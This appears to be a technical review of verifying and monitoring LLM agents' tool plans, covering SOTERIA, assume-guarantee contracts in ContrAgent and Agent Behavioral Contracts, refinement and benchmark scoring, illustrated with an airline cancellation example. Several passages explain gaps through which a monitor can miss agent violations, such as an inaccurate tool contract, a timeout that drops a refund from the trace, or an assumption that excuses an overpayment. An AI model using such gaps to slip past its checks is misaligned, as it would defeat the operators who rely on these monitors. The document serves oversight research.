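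Muise and colleagues extended regression to plans that leave the order of some steps open. Their method continues the plan if at least one permitted order could still be completed from some point onwards. On five standard planning problems, it could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states as monitoring a single fixed order, although the count includes states that could never occur. In artificial problems where no step depended on another, the advantage grew exponentially with the number of steps, but so did the number of conditions. The method became unwieldy beyond about 15 steps.

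The airline plan would gain little from this, because only its two checks can swap order, and PLANEX already handles that. If the agent computes the hours first, PLANEX runs the flown check next. The kernel of step 4 is then true, so PLANEX goes straight to the cancellation.

None of these methods determines how often the agent should check the state of the world. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* weighs the resources each observation takes against the chance that it would change the plan. By that reasoning, the agent should look up the flown status again just before the cancellation, but needn't recheck the booking time.

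### Checking a whole plan in SOTERIA

A language model writes an AI agent's plan, so the plan may be wrong before anything unexpected happens. SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs.

It uses two kinds of requirement. A language model drafts both from the written policy, and people then check them. A *tool contract* has a precondition Pₐ on the inputs of tool *a* and a postcondition Qₐ on its inputs and outputs. The contract applies wherever the plan uses the tool. A *policy specification* is a rule about the whole trace, such as that a check for flown flights must come before every cancellation.

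The model writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a kind of flowchart. Its nodes are points in the plan, and each arrow between them has at most one action, such as a tool call. An arrow can also have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far. The plan ends at an accepting node, where the task is complete, or at a halting node, where the agent can't safely go on.

He and colleagues use this faulty plan as an example:

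1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is at most 24, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

SOTERIA works forwards through the plan, keeping a formula Σ(s) for what is known at each node *s*. Following an arrow adds its guard, and calling a tool adds the tool's postcondition. Where two paths meet, SOTERIA joins their formulas with "or", because the agent could have arrived by either. At the cancellation node, Σ therefore contains the postconditions of the lookup and the hours calculation, and the condition that the hours are at most 24.

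For every call to a tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, SOTERIA tests whether:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

In words, what the earlier steps have established must be enough to guarantee the tool's precondition.

SOTERIA also checks that the plan can't get stuck. Every node that isn't an end point must be reachable, and at least one of the guards leaving it must be true whatever the data are, as Dijkstra required of branches. If the only guards were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", neither would be true for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and SOTERIA would reject the plan.

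According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a tool called Dafny translates a program and its conditions into an intermediate language, and an automated theorem prover called Z3 then tries to prove that the conditions hold.

SOTERIA rejects any plan whose arrows form a loop. Dijkstra noted that deriving a branch is fairly routine, whereas a loop requires someone to invent an invariant. Excluding loops keeps the checking automatic, but it limits what the model can express in a plan.

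### How SOTERIA rejects the faulty plan

The policy specification catches the error in the faulty plan, but the progress checks and the cancellation tool's precondition don't. The precondition misses it because a tool contract covers only the inputs to a call, not whether the agent ran an earlier check.

To test such rules, SOTERIA numbers the steps and logs the inputs and result of each call that a rule mentions. This bookkeeping exists only in the proof. At every end point of the plan, Dafny must prove that each logged cancellation came after a check that returned "true", meaning that no flight on the same reservation had been flown.

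On the path where the faulty plan cancels the reservation, the log has one cancellation and no flown checks, so the proof fails. SOTERIA rejects the plan and returns the broken rule to the model, which tries again. The plan must cancel only on a branch where the check returned "true", because a plan that called the check but ignored the result could still cancel after a "false".

Testing the rules at the end points has the same effect as adding the check results to the goal in PLANEX. A plan that skips the checks fails, even if it reaches the right final state.

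The bookkeeping also records which tools supplied the data in each variable, so a rule can require a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. It doesn't record which call supplied the data, so a plan that looked up reservations A and B and then refunded A with B's amount would apparently pass this rule. Step 5 of the airline plan is stricter because it requires the amount to equal the one in A's record.

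### Sub-plans as tools

Common procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, can have their own verified sub-plans. A larger plan uses a sub-plan as a tool and depends only on its contract, not its internal steps. The contract for cancelling guarantees that the reservation will be cancelled or, if the rules forbid that, unchanged. The larger plan must therefore check which outcome occurred before it issues a refund.

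This makes planning easier for the model. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA ended up with a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning rounds when the model could use sub-plans, and in 38 of 60 when it had to write everything out. But the check on the larger plan may miss a rule that connects a call inside one sub-plan to a call inside another, unless the contracts mention it.

### The monitor during the run

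By default, the plan only guides the agent, so the agent can depart from it even after it has been verified. Verification can also fail, and SOTERIA then normally goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. It therefore checks every call again during the run, and He and colleagues report no violations of their rules in tests with this monitor.

Before each call, the monitor tests the tool's precondition. It then adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if it would break any rule. The monitor needs no theorem prover because the actual values are now known. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and the monitor tests those when the task ends.

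If the postcondition is false after the call, the monitor aborts the run, whereas the loop in the previous section could retry or make a new plan. SOTERIA used that postcondition to work out what would be true at every later node.

SOTERIA treats a tool call that fails to run, for example because of a network timeout, as an ordinary error and lets the agent retry. The monitor adds a call to its trace only after the tool returns a result. If a refund went through just before the timeout, the trace would apparently have no entry for it, so a rule allowing only one refund would not block a second.

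### When a tool's contract is wrong

All of these derivations depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. He et al. state this as the assumption that a tool must deliver its postcondition whenever its precondition is true.

Suppose the airline's cancellation tool also refunds the customer automatically, but its description mentions only the cancellation. Regression would treat "no refund has gone out" as unchanged by step 4, and the plan would look correct. The agent would then pay the customer twice. SOTERIA's postcondition test wouldn't help, because the reservation is cancelled. PLANEX would avoid the second payment if it looked up the customer's refunds before step 5, since it would find the goal already true.

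A wrong contract for a checking tool is harder to notice. Suppose the flown check looks only at the last flight of a trip, although its contract requires it to look at all of them. For a customer who has flown out but not yet flown back, the tool returns "true". SOTERIA has verified the plan, and the trace contains the required check with the required answer, so the monitor allows the agent to cancel a partly flown trip. To find the error, someone would have to compare the tool's answers with the airline's flight records.

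## Dividing responsibility between the agent and its environment

Suppose an agent cancels a partly flown trip because a faulty check showed that none of it had been flown. To decide who is at fault, an overseer has to know what the agent was entitled to rely on. An *assume-guarantee contract* specifies this in advance by pairing an assumption about the agent's environment (its tools, the customer and any other agents) with a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption is true.

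### From preconditions to assumptions

A precondition is an assumption about the moment when a step starts. That is enough for a routine that runs alone, but a program that exchanges data with others also depends on what they do while it runs. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give the example of a program that reads a value from a shared register. If another program writes to the register during the read, the first can read nonsense, and no test at the start would prevent this.

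Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, had already specified each process in a network by a pair of assertions, analogous to a precondition and a postcondition. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), Abadi and Lamport credit the assumption/guarantee form to Jones's 1983 work. Engineers then used it to divide work between companies. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, describe technical contracts that complement the legal ones between a manufacturer and its suppliers, so that each supplier can develop its part independently. Their monograph *Contracts for System Design* (2018) aimed to give the field a unified mathematical treatment. An airline that buys its agent from one company and its refund-policy service from another has much the same problem of dividing work between suppliers.

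In the mathematical version, a behaviour is one possible run, including what the environment does. A is the set of behaviours in which the assumption is true, and G is the set in which the guarantee is true. A component M meets the contract (A, G) if

M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

where Ā contains every behaviour outside A. In words, each of the component's behaviours must either keep the guarantee or occur in an environment that broke the assumption. Suppose the contract assumes that the policy service supplies the correct refund limit, and guarantees that the agent stays within that limit. The agent breaks this contract only if the service supplied the correct limit and the agent exceeded it.

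An assumption does not oblige the environment to do anything. Abadi and Lamport point out that a system cannot stop its user from pressing two keys at once, so its builders can only ensure that it works properly if the user presses one key at a time.

Two tests catch useless contracts. A contract is *consistent* if some component could meet it (G ∪ Ā is not empty), and *compatible* if some environment could satisfy its assumption (A is not empty). Both tests are weak. For example, a contract with an impossible guarantee still counts as consistent if its assumption can fail, because any behaviour outside A meets the contract.

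### Chaining two steps

Hoare's rule of composition joined two steps through one shared condition. Abadi and Lamport use a more flexible version, in which the conditions need not be identical:

P ⇒ P₁, {P₁} S₁ {Q₁}, Q₁ ⇒ P₂, {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} and Q₂ ⇒ Q together give {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}

The middle requirement, Q₁ ⇒ P₂, is that the first step's guarantee must imply the second step's assumption. Take the flown check followed by the cancellation, leaving aside the 24-hour rule:

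| | Chain that composes | Chain that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The check guarantees, if it answers "true" | Every flight on A is unflown | The last flight on A is unflown |
| The cancellation assumes | Every flight on A is unflown | Every flight on A is unflown |
| Does the guarantee imply the assumption? | Yes | No, because the customer may have flown out but not back |

In the failing chain, both steps satisfy their contracts. The check meets its guarantee, and the cancellation's guarantee doesn't apply because its assumption is false. Whoever joined the two steps made the mistake. In the earlier example of a faulty flown check, the tool's contract overstated what the tool did, which hid the problem. When the contract is accurate, anyone can find the problem before the agent runs by testing whether the check's guarantee implies the cancellation's assumption.

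The airline could fix the chain by making the check cover every flight. It could also restrict the chain to trips with a single flight, where the last flight is the only one. A general formula for combining contracts, given in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), produces a restriction of this kind:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (all behaviours outside G₁ ∩ G₂)

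The formula applies to *saturated* contracts, in which the guarantee G already includes every behaviour outside the assumption A. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) explains that saturating a contract changes neither which components meet it nor which environments suit it. The combined assumption covers behaviours in which both assumptions hold and those in which a component broke its guarantee.

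On a half-flown trip, the check meets its guarantee and the cancellation meets its saturated guarantee, but the cancellation's assumption is false, so the trip falls outside the combined assumption. The combined contract is valid but does not cover half-flown trips, and an overseer who reads only the guarantee could easily miss this.

### When two components rely on each other

The airline's steps run in order, so each can rely on the earlier ones. Two agents working at the same time may each rely on the other, which makes the reasoning circular.

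Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and the other copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that *c* stays 0 if *d* does, and the second guarantees that *d* stays 0 if *c* does. Both variables therefore stay 0, because whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee while its assumption still held.

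If the contracts say "eventually becomes 1" instead of "stays 0", each process still meets its contract, since it would copy a 1 if it received one, but both variables stay at 0 forever. An airline could have the same problem if its refund agent pays only after the approval agent approves, and the approval agent approves only after it sees a payment record. Both agents would meet their contracts, but the customer would never get the refund.

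"Stays 0" is a *safety* property: if it fails, it fails at a definite moment. "Eventually becomes 1" is a *liveness* property, which no finite amount of waiting can disprove. Abadi and Lamport's 1993 theorem allows the circular reasoning if the assumptions are safety properties and some further conditions hold. The guarantees may include liveness properties, and usually should, because an agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property.

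Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that a circular assume-guarantee rule that never approves a bad combination must also fail to prove some good ones. For agents, a practical precaution is to put a deadline on anything one agent expects from another. If the expectation is "The approver will answer within an hour", a monitor can detect a failure once the hour has passed.

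### ContrAgent

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) applied assume-guarantee contracts to language-model agents in a system called ContrAgent. They started from open-source software made by Sponsio Labs, where two of them work.

ContrAgent builds its contracts from simple tests of two kinds. *Agent predicates* depend on what the agent does, such as which tool it calls, with what arguments and how often. *Environment predicates* depend on tool results, user input, permissions and the actions of other agents. The guarantee can use both kinds, but the assumption can use only environment predicates, so an agent's tool calls cannot directly break the assumption. Words such as "always", "until" and "eventually" turn the tests into rules about the whole trace.

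As the trace grows, each contract has one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | During the run | When the run has ended |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed, and nothing later can repair it | The assumption was false |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed beyond repair, but the assumption has not | The assumption was true and the guarantee was false |
| ACTIVE | Neither of these has happened yet | Both were true |

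A contract can be ACTIVE before the agent has done everything it should. If the guarantee requires a confirmation after every refund, the contract stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is outstanding and becomes FAIL if the run ends without one.

In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a contract's guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and limits refunds to $42. The contract includes no assumptions about the environment. After the approval, the agent proposes a $50 refund. The verdict becomes FAIL, and the monitor blocks the call before the money moves. The monitor's report identifies the contract, the action, and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. The agent is at fault here because the guarantee failed.

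They also describe a contract that assumes a policy service will supply valid authorisation data and guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the service's reply omits the limit and the assumption tests for that, the verdict becomes IDLE and the report identifies the environment as the source of the problem. ContrAgent can also withhold the bad reply from the agent.

If someone at the airline instead misplaces a decimal point and the service returns a limit of $420, the reply looks valid and a $50 refund is within the limit. The verdict remains ACTIVE, so ContrAgent assigns no fault, although the airline has overpaid. A monitor with its own copy of the limits could detect the bad reply, but it could then also check the refund against them directly. ContrAgent can therefore assign fault to the environment only for errors that its predicates can recognise.

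The two groups are also not fully separate, because the agent's actions can affect environment predicates. If the agent asks the policy service about the wrong customer, the service may correctly reply that it has no such record. The reply is an environment predicate, so an assumption that requires a limit would fail, and the report would list the agent's mistake as an environment failure. Xiao and colleagues recommend that an operator inspect the trace, which would usually reveal the mistake.

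ContrAgent checks each contract separately, then searches the collection for conflicts, which are sets of contracts whose assumptions can all hold at once but whose guarantees cannot. Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across agents to future work. In one benchmark, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests that were blocked from 32% to 98%.

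### How an assumption can excuse an agent

The more a contract assumes, the easier it is to meet. Suppose the refund contract assumes that the policy service answers within a second, that the customer states the right amount, and that no other agent touches the booking. If all three assumptions hold in only one run out of ten, the agent can exceed the limit in the other nine without breaking the contract. The contract would still pass the compatibility test, which requires only one suitable environment.

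A low rate of FAIL verdicts therefore means little unless the overseer also knows how often the verdict was IDLE. If an agent has no violations in 1,000 runs but the contract was IDLE in 900 of them, the overseer has evidence from only 100 runs.

An assumption can also remove a limit when it is most needed. If the policy service fails, the contract no longer requires the agent to stay within any limit, but an airline would presumably want no refunds until the service recovers. ContrAgent's blocking reduces this danger, and the contract can also address it. A guarantee may mention environment predicates, so it can forbid the agent to issue a refund without a valid limit. This rule has to be in a contract that doesn't assume the service works.

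A later failure in the environment can also excuse an earlier violation by the agent. Suppose the agent pays $50 despite a valid $42 limit, and five minutes later the policy service returns an unreadable reply. If the contract assumes that the service works throughout the run, this failure makes the assumption false, and the overpayment no longer counts as a violation. Abadi and Lamport found this loophole in their own 1993 formulation. Their 1995 paper closes it by requiring the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption.

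ContrAgent's definitions reopen the loophole, because IDLE takes priority over FAIL. This matters less during a live run, since the monitor would block the $50 refund when the agent proposed it. When ContrAgent scores a recorded run, the final verdict would be IDLE, but replaying the trace also produces a verdict after every action. A reviewer can therefore look for the first verdict that isn't ACTIVE, which here would be FAIL.

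### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a framework that allows for the randomness of language models. Its contracts attach preconditions and invariants to the agent's whole session rather than to single steps. They also include *governance rules*, which apply to every action (a spending limit, for example), and a *recovery* mechanism, which specifies what to do after certain violations. Bhardwaj is a senior manager at the consultancy Accenture and declares that a patent is pending.

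Invariants and governance rules can be *hard* or *soft*. The agent must never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one, such as one about tone, if it recovers soon enough.

An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session if, given that the preconditions were true at the start, it meets two requirements, each with probability at least *p*. It must never break a hard rule, and whenever the share of soft rules it is keeping falls below 1 − δ, the share must return to at least that level within *k* steps. With *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.1, *k* = 3 and ten soft rules, the agent may break one soft rule indefinitely. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to correct at least one of them.

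Recovery helps only with soft rules. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent has a 99% chance of complying at each of 100 independent steps, so its chance of complying throughout is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If recovery corrects 95% of violations, the agent has at least a 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95% chance of finishing with no uncorrected violations. For a hard rule, such as never refunding more than the limit, its chance of complying is still 37%.

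Establishing a high *p* also takes many tests. Bhardwaj's main experiments used 30 sessions per model and condition. Even 30 sessions without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 9%.

#### Combining two agents

Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which agent A can pass its work to agent B and both contracts will hold for the whole chain:

1. A's output has the type that B expects.
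2. A's postcondition, together with a condition on the handoff, implies B's precondition.
3. B's rules forbid no action that A's rules allow.
4. If A's recovery mechanism runs, the result still satisfies B's precondition.

The second condition is the chain rule again, but the framework oddly defines A's postcondition as requiring only that A's invariants are true at the end. Invariants must also be true at the start, so they cannot simply state that the reservation is now cancelled. The handoff condition therefore has to specify what the agent was meant to achieve.

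The third condition is stricter than many airlines would want. It would rule out a chain in which the first agent may issue refunds and the second may not, even though limiting each agent's permissions is an ordinary safety measure. The fourth condition is a useful addition to the older theory. In Bhardwaj's loan example, an agent that analyses applications recovers from an error by requesting the applicant's data again, but the new data no longer meet the next agent's requirements.

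The chances of success multiply along the chain. If each of five agents meets its contract 95% of the time and each of the four handoffs works 98% of the time, the whole chain succeeds at least about 71% of the time (0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴). This assumes that an agent's failures don't depend on what happened inside earlier agents. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, agents that run on the same model may share weaknesses, in which case the figure is too optimistic.

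#### The drift bound

*Drift* is Bhardwaj's score for how far an agent has moved from its contract, from 0 to 1. It combines the share of rules broken with the difference between the agent's mix of actions and a reference mix. The theory models drift D with this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts by itself, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. The correction grows with the drift, so drift settles on average at D* = α/γ. If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.1, that level is 0.2. An agent that starts at zero reaches an average of only 0.14 after 12 turns.

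D* is a long-run average, and the model predicts that drift will be above it half the time. Bhardwaj's requirement that γ be greater than α only ensures that D* is below 1, the highest possible score, so a useful bound requires a much larger γ.

The formula is correct for any agent that obeys the equation, but agents may not obey it. Bhardwaj tested four models in 12-turn conversations about financial advice. Under the equation, average drift that starts below D* should rise fastest at first and then level off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed at about 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other models also drifted more in the second half, so the conversations were too short to show where drift would settle. The fitted equation explained between 49% and 75% of the variation. The paper's main result, D* < 0.27, seems to come from the highest drift observed (0.264)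 and not from an estimate of α/γ.

The experiments also give little evidence that contracts reduce drift. Bhardwaj did not measure drift in agents without contracts, so there is no baseline. In a separate test, removing the recovery mechanism should have weakened the correction and increased drift, but average drift was the same to three decimal places in all four models, and the average number of soft violations was the same to two. Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, but independent sessions should have differed at least slightly by chance, so the conditions may have shared the same conversations.

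#### What the contracts detected

In Bhardwaj's main result, from 420 conversations with seven models, agents with a contract had 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, and agents without one had 0 to 0.3. Bhardwaj argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But Bhardwaj also reports running the same evaluator over the conversations without contracts, which should have revealed those violations too. Either the agents broke more soft rules when they were told about them, or the evaluator treated the two groups differently.

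The results for hard rules are easier to interpret. Average compliance was 97.3% with a contract and 96.1% without, and most of the difference came from two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The software also found every violation in 200 prepared scenarios, but Bhardwaj notes that this tests only whether it applies its own rules consistently. The scenarios already contained facts that a real monitor would have to determine, such as whether a message included personal information.

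## Which alternative actions a contract accepts

An agent rarely carries out a plan exactly as written. It may repeat a lookup, swap the order of two checks or use a different tool, and such changes are often harmless. Step contracts allow any action that satisfies their conditions, so stronger conditions allow less variation.

### When one step can replace another

Computer scientists call a safe replacement a *refinement*. Suppose a step in the plan has precondition P and postcondition Q, and a possible replacement has precondition P′ and postcondition Q′. The replacement refines the original step if two things are true:

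- P ⇒ P′. The replacement works wherever the original had to work.
- P ∧ Q′ ⇒ Q. If P was true at the start, the replacement ends only where Q allows.

Ralph-Johan Back, Carroll Morgan and others developed this idea into the *refinement calculus* from the late 1970s, using Dijkstra's weakest preconditions. A program T refines a program S if wp(S, R) ⇒ wp(T, R) for every condition R. In other words, T is certain to achieve any result that S is certain to achieve. Replacing one step with a refinement then refines the whole plan, so nobody has to recheck the other steps, provided the contract includes everything they rely on.

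Here are three possible replacements for the refund in step 5 of the airline plan:

| Replacement | Works wherever the precondition is true? | Ends only where the postcondition allows? | Refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund tool that also accepts active reservations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A refund tool with a $500 limit | No, it fails for larger amounts | Yes | No |
| A travel voucher of the same value | Yes | No, the airline has issued no refund | No |

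The tool with the limit would still be fine for a $300 refund. Refinement covers every run in which the step could occur, while a monitor checks only the current run.

The first replacement can refund a reservation that is still active, but the overseer has not allowed the agent to do that. A precondition in ordinary software mainly describes what a routine needs to work, but in an approved plan it can also describe what the agent has permission to do. The monitor must therefore keep testing the plan's precondition, even if the new tool would work without it.

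*A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) applies similar rules to whole software objects. It also requires a replacement to preserve the original's invariants and its *history constraints*, which restrict how an object can change over time. For example, a set with a delete operation can't replace a set that only grows, even if the shared operations behave identically. Similarly, a new booking system might cancel reservations correctly but also let other programs reinstate them. If the plan relies on cancellations being permanent, the new system is not a safe replacement.

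### Counting the accepted runs

In the airline plan, the lookup must come first because both checks use its data. The checks can then come in either order, and the cancellation and the refund follow them. The step contracts therefore accept two orders of the five steps, while the action-sequence standard accepts one.

The number depends on what each tool needs as input. In the worked example by He and colleagues, the flown check needs only the reservation number, so it could also run before the lookup. That would make three orders for the read-only steps:

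1. lookup, flown check, hours
2. lookup, hours, flown check
3. flown check, lookup, hours

(Their full list of rules requires the flown check to use the flights that the lookup returned, which brings the number back to two.)

The number of valid orders grows quickly with the length of the task. If a customer asks to cancel two reservations, the five steps for one can be interleaved with the five steps for the other in 252 ways. Each reservation's steps have two valid orders, so there are 252 × 2 × 2 = 1,008 valid orders in total.

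The contracts also accept 24 different sequences of six calls in which the agent repeats one of the three read-only steps once, anywhere in the run. They don't limit the number of repeats.

Counting calls is a poor way for an overseer to limit repeats and save time and money. In *RideWay* (2026), two people compared 23 pairs of runs that differed in their use of tools. They agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs, but an automatic efficiency score matched one person's choices on only 52% and the other's on 61%. A count of calls can't distinguish an extra call that protects the user from one that wastes effort. In the airline plan, for example, a second flown check just before the cancellation is a sensible precaution.

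Repeating a check can also expose a badly written condition. The rule from He and colleagues requires *some* earlier flown check to have returned "true". Suppose the first check returns "true", a flight then leaves, and a second check returns "false". The first result still satisfies the rule, so the monitor would allow the cancellation. The condition should refer to the most recent result.

It is harder to decide whether using a substitute tool follows the plan. The agent could find out whether any flights have been flown by looking up the status of each one separately. The airline plan's postcondition for step 2 would accept this, because it requires only a yes-or-no answer in the record. The rule from He and colleagues names a particular tool, so the monitor would block the cancellation until the agent had called that tool. Their rule for bookings is more flexible and accepts a search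 with either of two flight-search tools. Naming tools makes the monitor simpler, because it doesn't have to work out whether some other result answers the same question.

### Conditions that are too detailed or too loose

A postcondition can be so detailed that it just restates the action. If step 4 required the record to show a call to the cancellation tool immediately after the hours calculation, the agent could no longer swap the checks or look up the reservation again before cancelling. Conditions on the world are less prone to this problem than conditions on the record, which can name the action itself. For example, a condition on the airline's database accepts any action that leaves the database in the required state.

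A postcondition can also be too loose. If step 5 required only that the customer receive something worth the amount paid, the agent could satisfy it by sending a voucher to a customer who was entitled to money.

He and colleagues' cancellation rule seems too loose in a less obvious way. In the run described earlier, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which the 24-hour limit doesn't cover, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues object to the upgrade, but their rule requires only an earlier lookup that showed business class. If the agent had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and run the flown check, the cancellation would have satisfied the rule. None of their cancellation or modification rules forbids the upgrade. To prevent this, the cancellation rule would have to refer to the cabin class the reservation had before the agent changed it.

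Regression gives the minimum postcondition for each step, which is whatever the later steps and the goal require from it. Any further requirement should correspond to a rule the overseer can name, because otherwise it restricts the agent for no reason.

### Guiding the agent or binding it to the plan

Even with good conditions, a system can restrict the agent further by enforcing the plan itself. SOTERIA, for example, can run in guided or strict mode.

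In its default guided mode, SOTERIA shows the agent the plan as a flowchart and simplifies it as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, SOTERIA removes the branch for bookings made within the last 24 hours. The agent may still make any call that the monitor allows.

In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan permits at its current point. SOTERIA doesn't check the rules separately in this mode, so it accepts only fully verified plans. In one example, the agent tries to cancel before running the flown check. SOTERIA blocks the call and lists the permitted actions, and the agent then runs the check. But strict mode would also block the hours calculation at that point, even though the two checks can run in either order. The plan could include both orders as separate branches, but the model would have to write them out. Since plans can't contain loops,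 they also can't let the agent repeat a lookup any number of times.

The main argument for strict mode is that nobody has to anticipate every bad action. An ordinary cancellation plan has no step that upgrades the cabin, so strict mode would block the upgrade even though the written rules allow it. This protection fails if the model puts the upgrade into the plan, because SOTERIA verifies the plan against the same rules. A person who reads the plan before approving it might still notice the upgrade.

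He et al. suggest strict mode for high-stakes work. Their main experiments used guided mode, so the results don't show how many harmless actions strict mode would block. A compromise would be to bind the agent to the plan only for calls that change a booking or move money.

### When a filter leaves only one tool

A system can also use contracts to decide which tools the agent sees. ToolGate, described earlier, rules out tools whose preconditions are false. The program in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) shows the agent only one tool at a time. It describes each tool by the facts it needs and produces, much as STRIPS does, then finds the shortest sequence of tools that leads to the goal and shows the agent only the first one. If the user asks to move a dentist appointment, the agent first sees only the calendar search, and then only the tool that updates an event.

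In the tests with 100 tools, the agent saw one tool at each step. When the program removed only the tools whose preconditions were false, the agent saw 5.73 on average. With one visible tool, the agent can still choose the arguments, but the contracts now prescribe the sequence of actions.

In the airline plan, either check would be a good next step after the lookup. Babu and Iyer's experiments break such ties by showing the agent only one tool, so it couldn't choose even between the two checks. The shortest sequence also leaves out any precaution that the contracts don't require, such as reading the flights back to the customer.

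Of the three arrangements below, showing only the next tool worked best, but hiding just the tools whose preconditions were false worked worse than showing every tool:

| Tools the agent could see | Success in *ToolChoiceConfusion* | Success in *ToolMenuBench* |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83% | 32.1% |
| Tools whose preconditions were true | 65% | 24.0% |
| Usually one tool, the next on a shortest path | 99% | 85.7% |

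The second set of results comes from Babu and Iyer's *ToolMenuBench* (2026), which used newer models and up to 250 tools. But both benchmarks favour prescription, because each task has one intended sequence and the tools are simulated. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, a run fails if the agent picks a tool for which the benchmark has no prepared result, even if that tool would have worked. Two of the four models in that paper completed every task even with all 100 tools visible. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that showing only one tool may be too restrictive when a tool fails unexpectedly.

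The method also depends on having the right goal. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) tested it on requests that included vague ones such as "take care of this email", which could mean replying to the email or deleting it. When the program always chose the most likely goal, the agent pursued the wrong one in 19.4% of runs. Letting the agent ask the user about unclear requests reduced this to 2.5%.

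### Benchmarks that accept several routes

People who design tests for agents face a similar problem, because a test that accepts only one route will fail agents that find another. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, define each task by *milestones*, which are events that must happen, and *minefields*, which are events that must not. In one task, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. It has four milestones:

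1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The first and last milestones are conditions on the world, so any way of achieving them counts. The other two each require a specific tool, so an agent that found the phone number in an old message would miss milestone 2.

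ToolSandbox gives each milestone a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an event in the run matches it. It then finds the set of matches with the highest average score among those that follow a permitted order. If the run contains a forbidden event, called a minefield, the total is zero. One minefield is calculating a time difference when the agent cannot find out the current time.

An average is more lenient than a contract, which requires every condition to be true. If the messaging tool failed after the first three milestones, the run could score 0.75 even though the phone had sent no message. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which uses ToolSandbox, counts any score above 0.55 as a success.

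AppWorld, another benchmark from 2024, tests the final state of its simulated apps, including whether the agent made unwanted changes. *ARE* (2025) describes a checking program from Meta that is stricter about the agent's steps. It ignores reads and compares the agent's *write actions*, which are calls that change something, with an answer key. The agent must make exactly the changes in the key, and each must come after any changes it depends on. Independent changes can come in any order. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used this program for tasks on a simulated phone. The same answer keys could be used when other AI agents replaced the phone's apps, because the required changes stayed the same.

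Ignoring reads would be risky for an overseer. The airline run that never checked whether the flight had been flown would pass, because the missing call was a read. The program is strict about substitute writes, so a run fails if the agent uses a different messaging app from the one in the answer key. This assumes that the task made the user's preference clear.

Some benchmarks list the accepted routes instead. According to *DetourBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark used a set of acceptable paths that people had checked. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) prompts a language model to list every order of calls that would still give the right answer. With step contracts, nobody has to list the routes in advance, because a program can test whatever route the agent takes.

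### How often trace matching rejects valid runs

Some tests still compare an agent's run with a single reference trace. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), software for testing agents before release, has a strict mode that requires the exact sequence of tool names. Its relaxed mode allows extra calls between the expected ones but requires the same order. Both modes would reject the airline run with the swapped checks.

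Nobody seems to have published how often strict matching rejects valid runs by AI agents. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) says trace matching often has a high rate of false rejections because annotators can't foresee every route. Babu and Iyer's first benchmark gives some indirect evidence. With all 100 tools visible, the model Nova 2 Lite completed every task but made an average of 1.10 calls per task that differed from the reference. Strict matching would have failed at least some of these successful runs, although the average doesn't show how many. Some of the departures were undesirable, since the model made an average of 0.11 changes per task too early.

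Whether a different route is valid can depend on what the overseer values. In an example from *CostBench* (2025), the agent reached the goal with three tools, but the reference route used two different ones, so the agent scored zero for exact matching. But the agent's route cost more than the reference, which might matter to whoever was paying.

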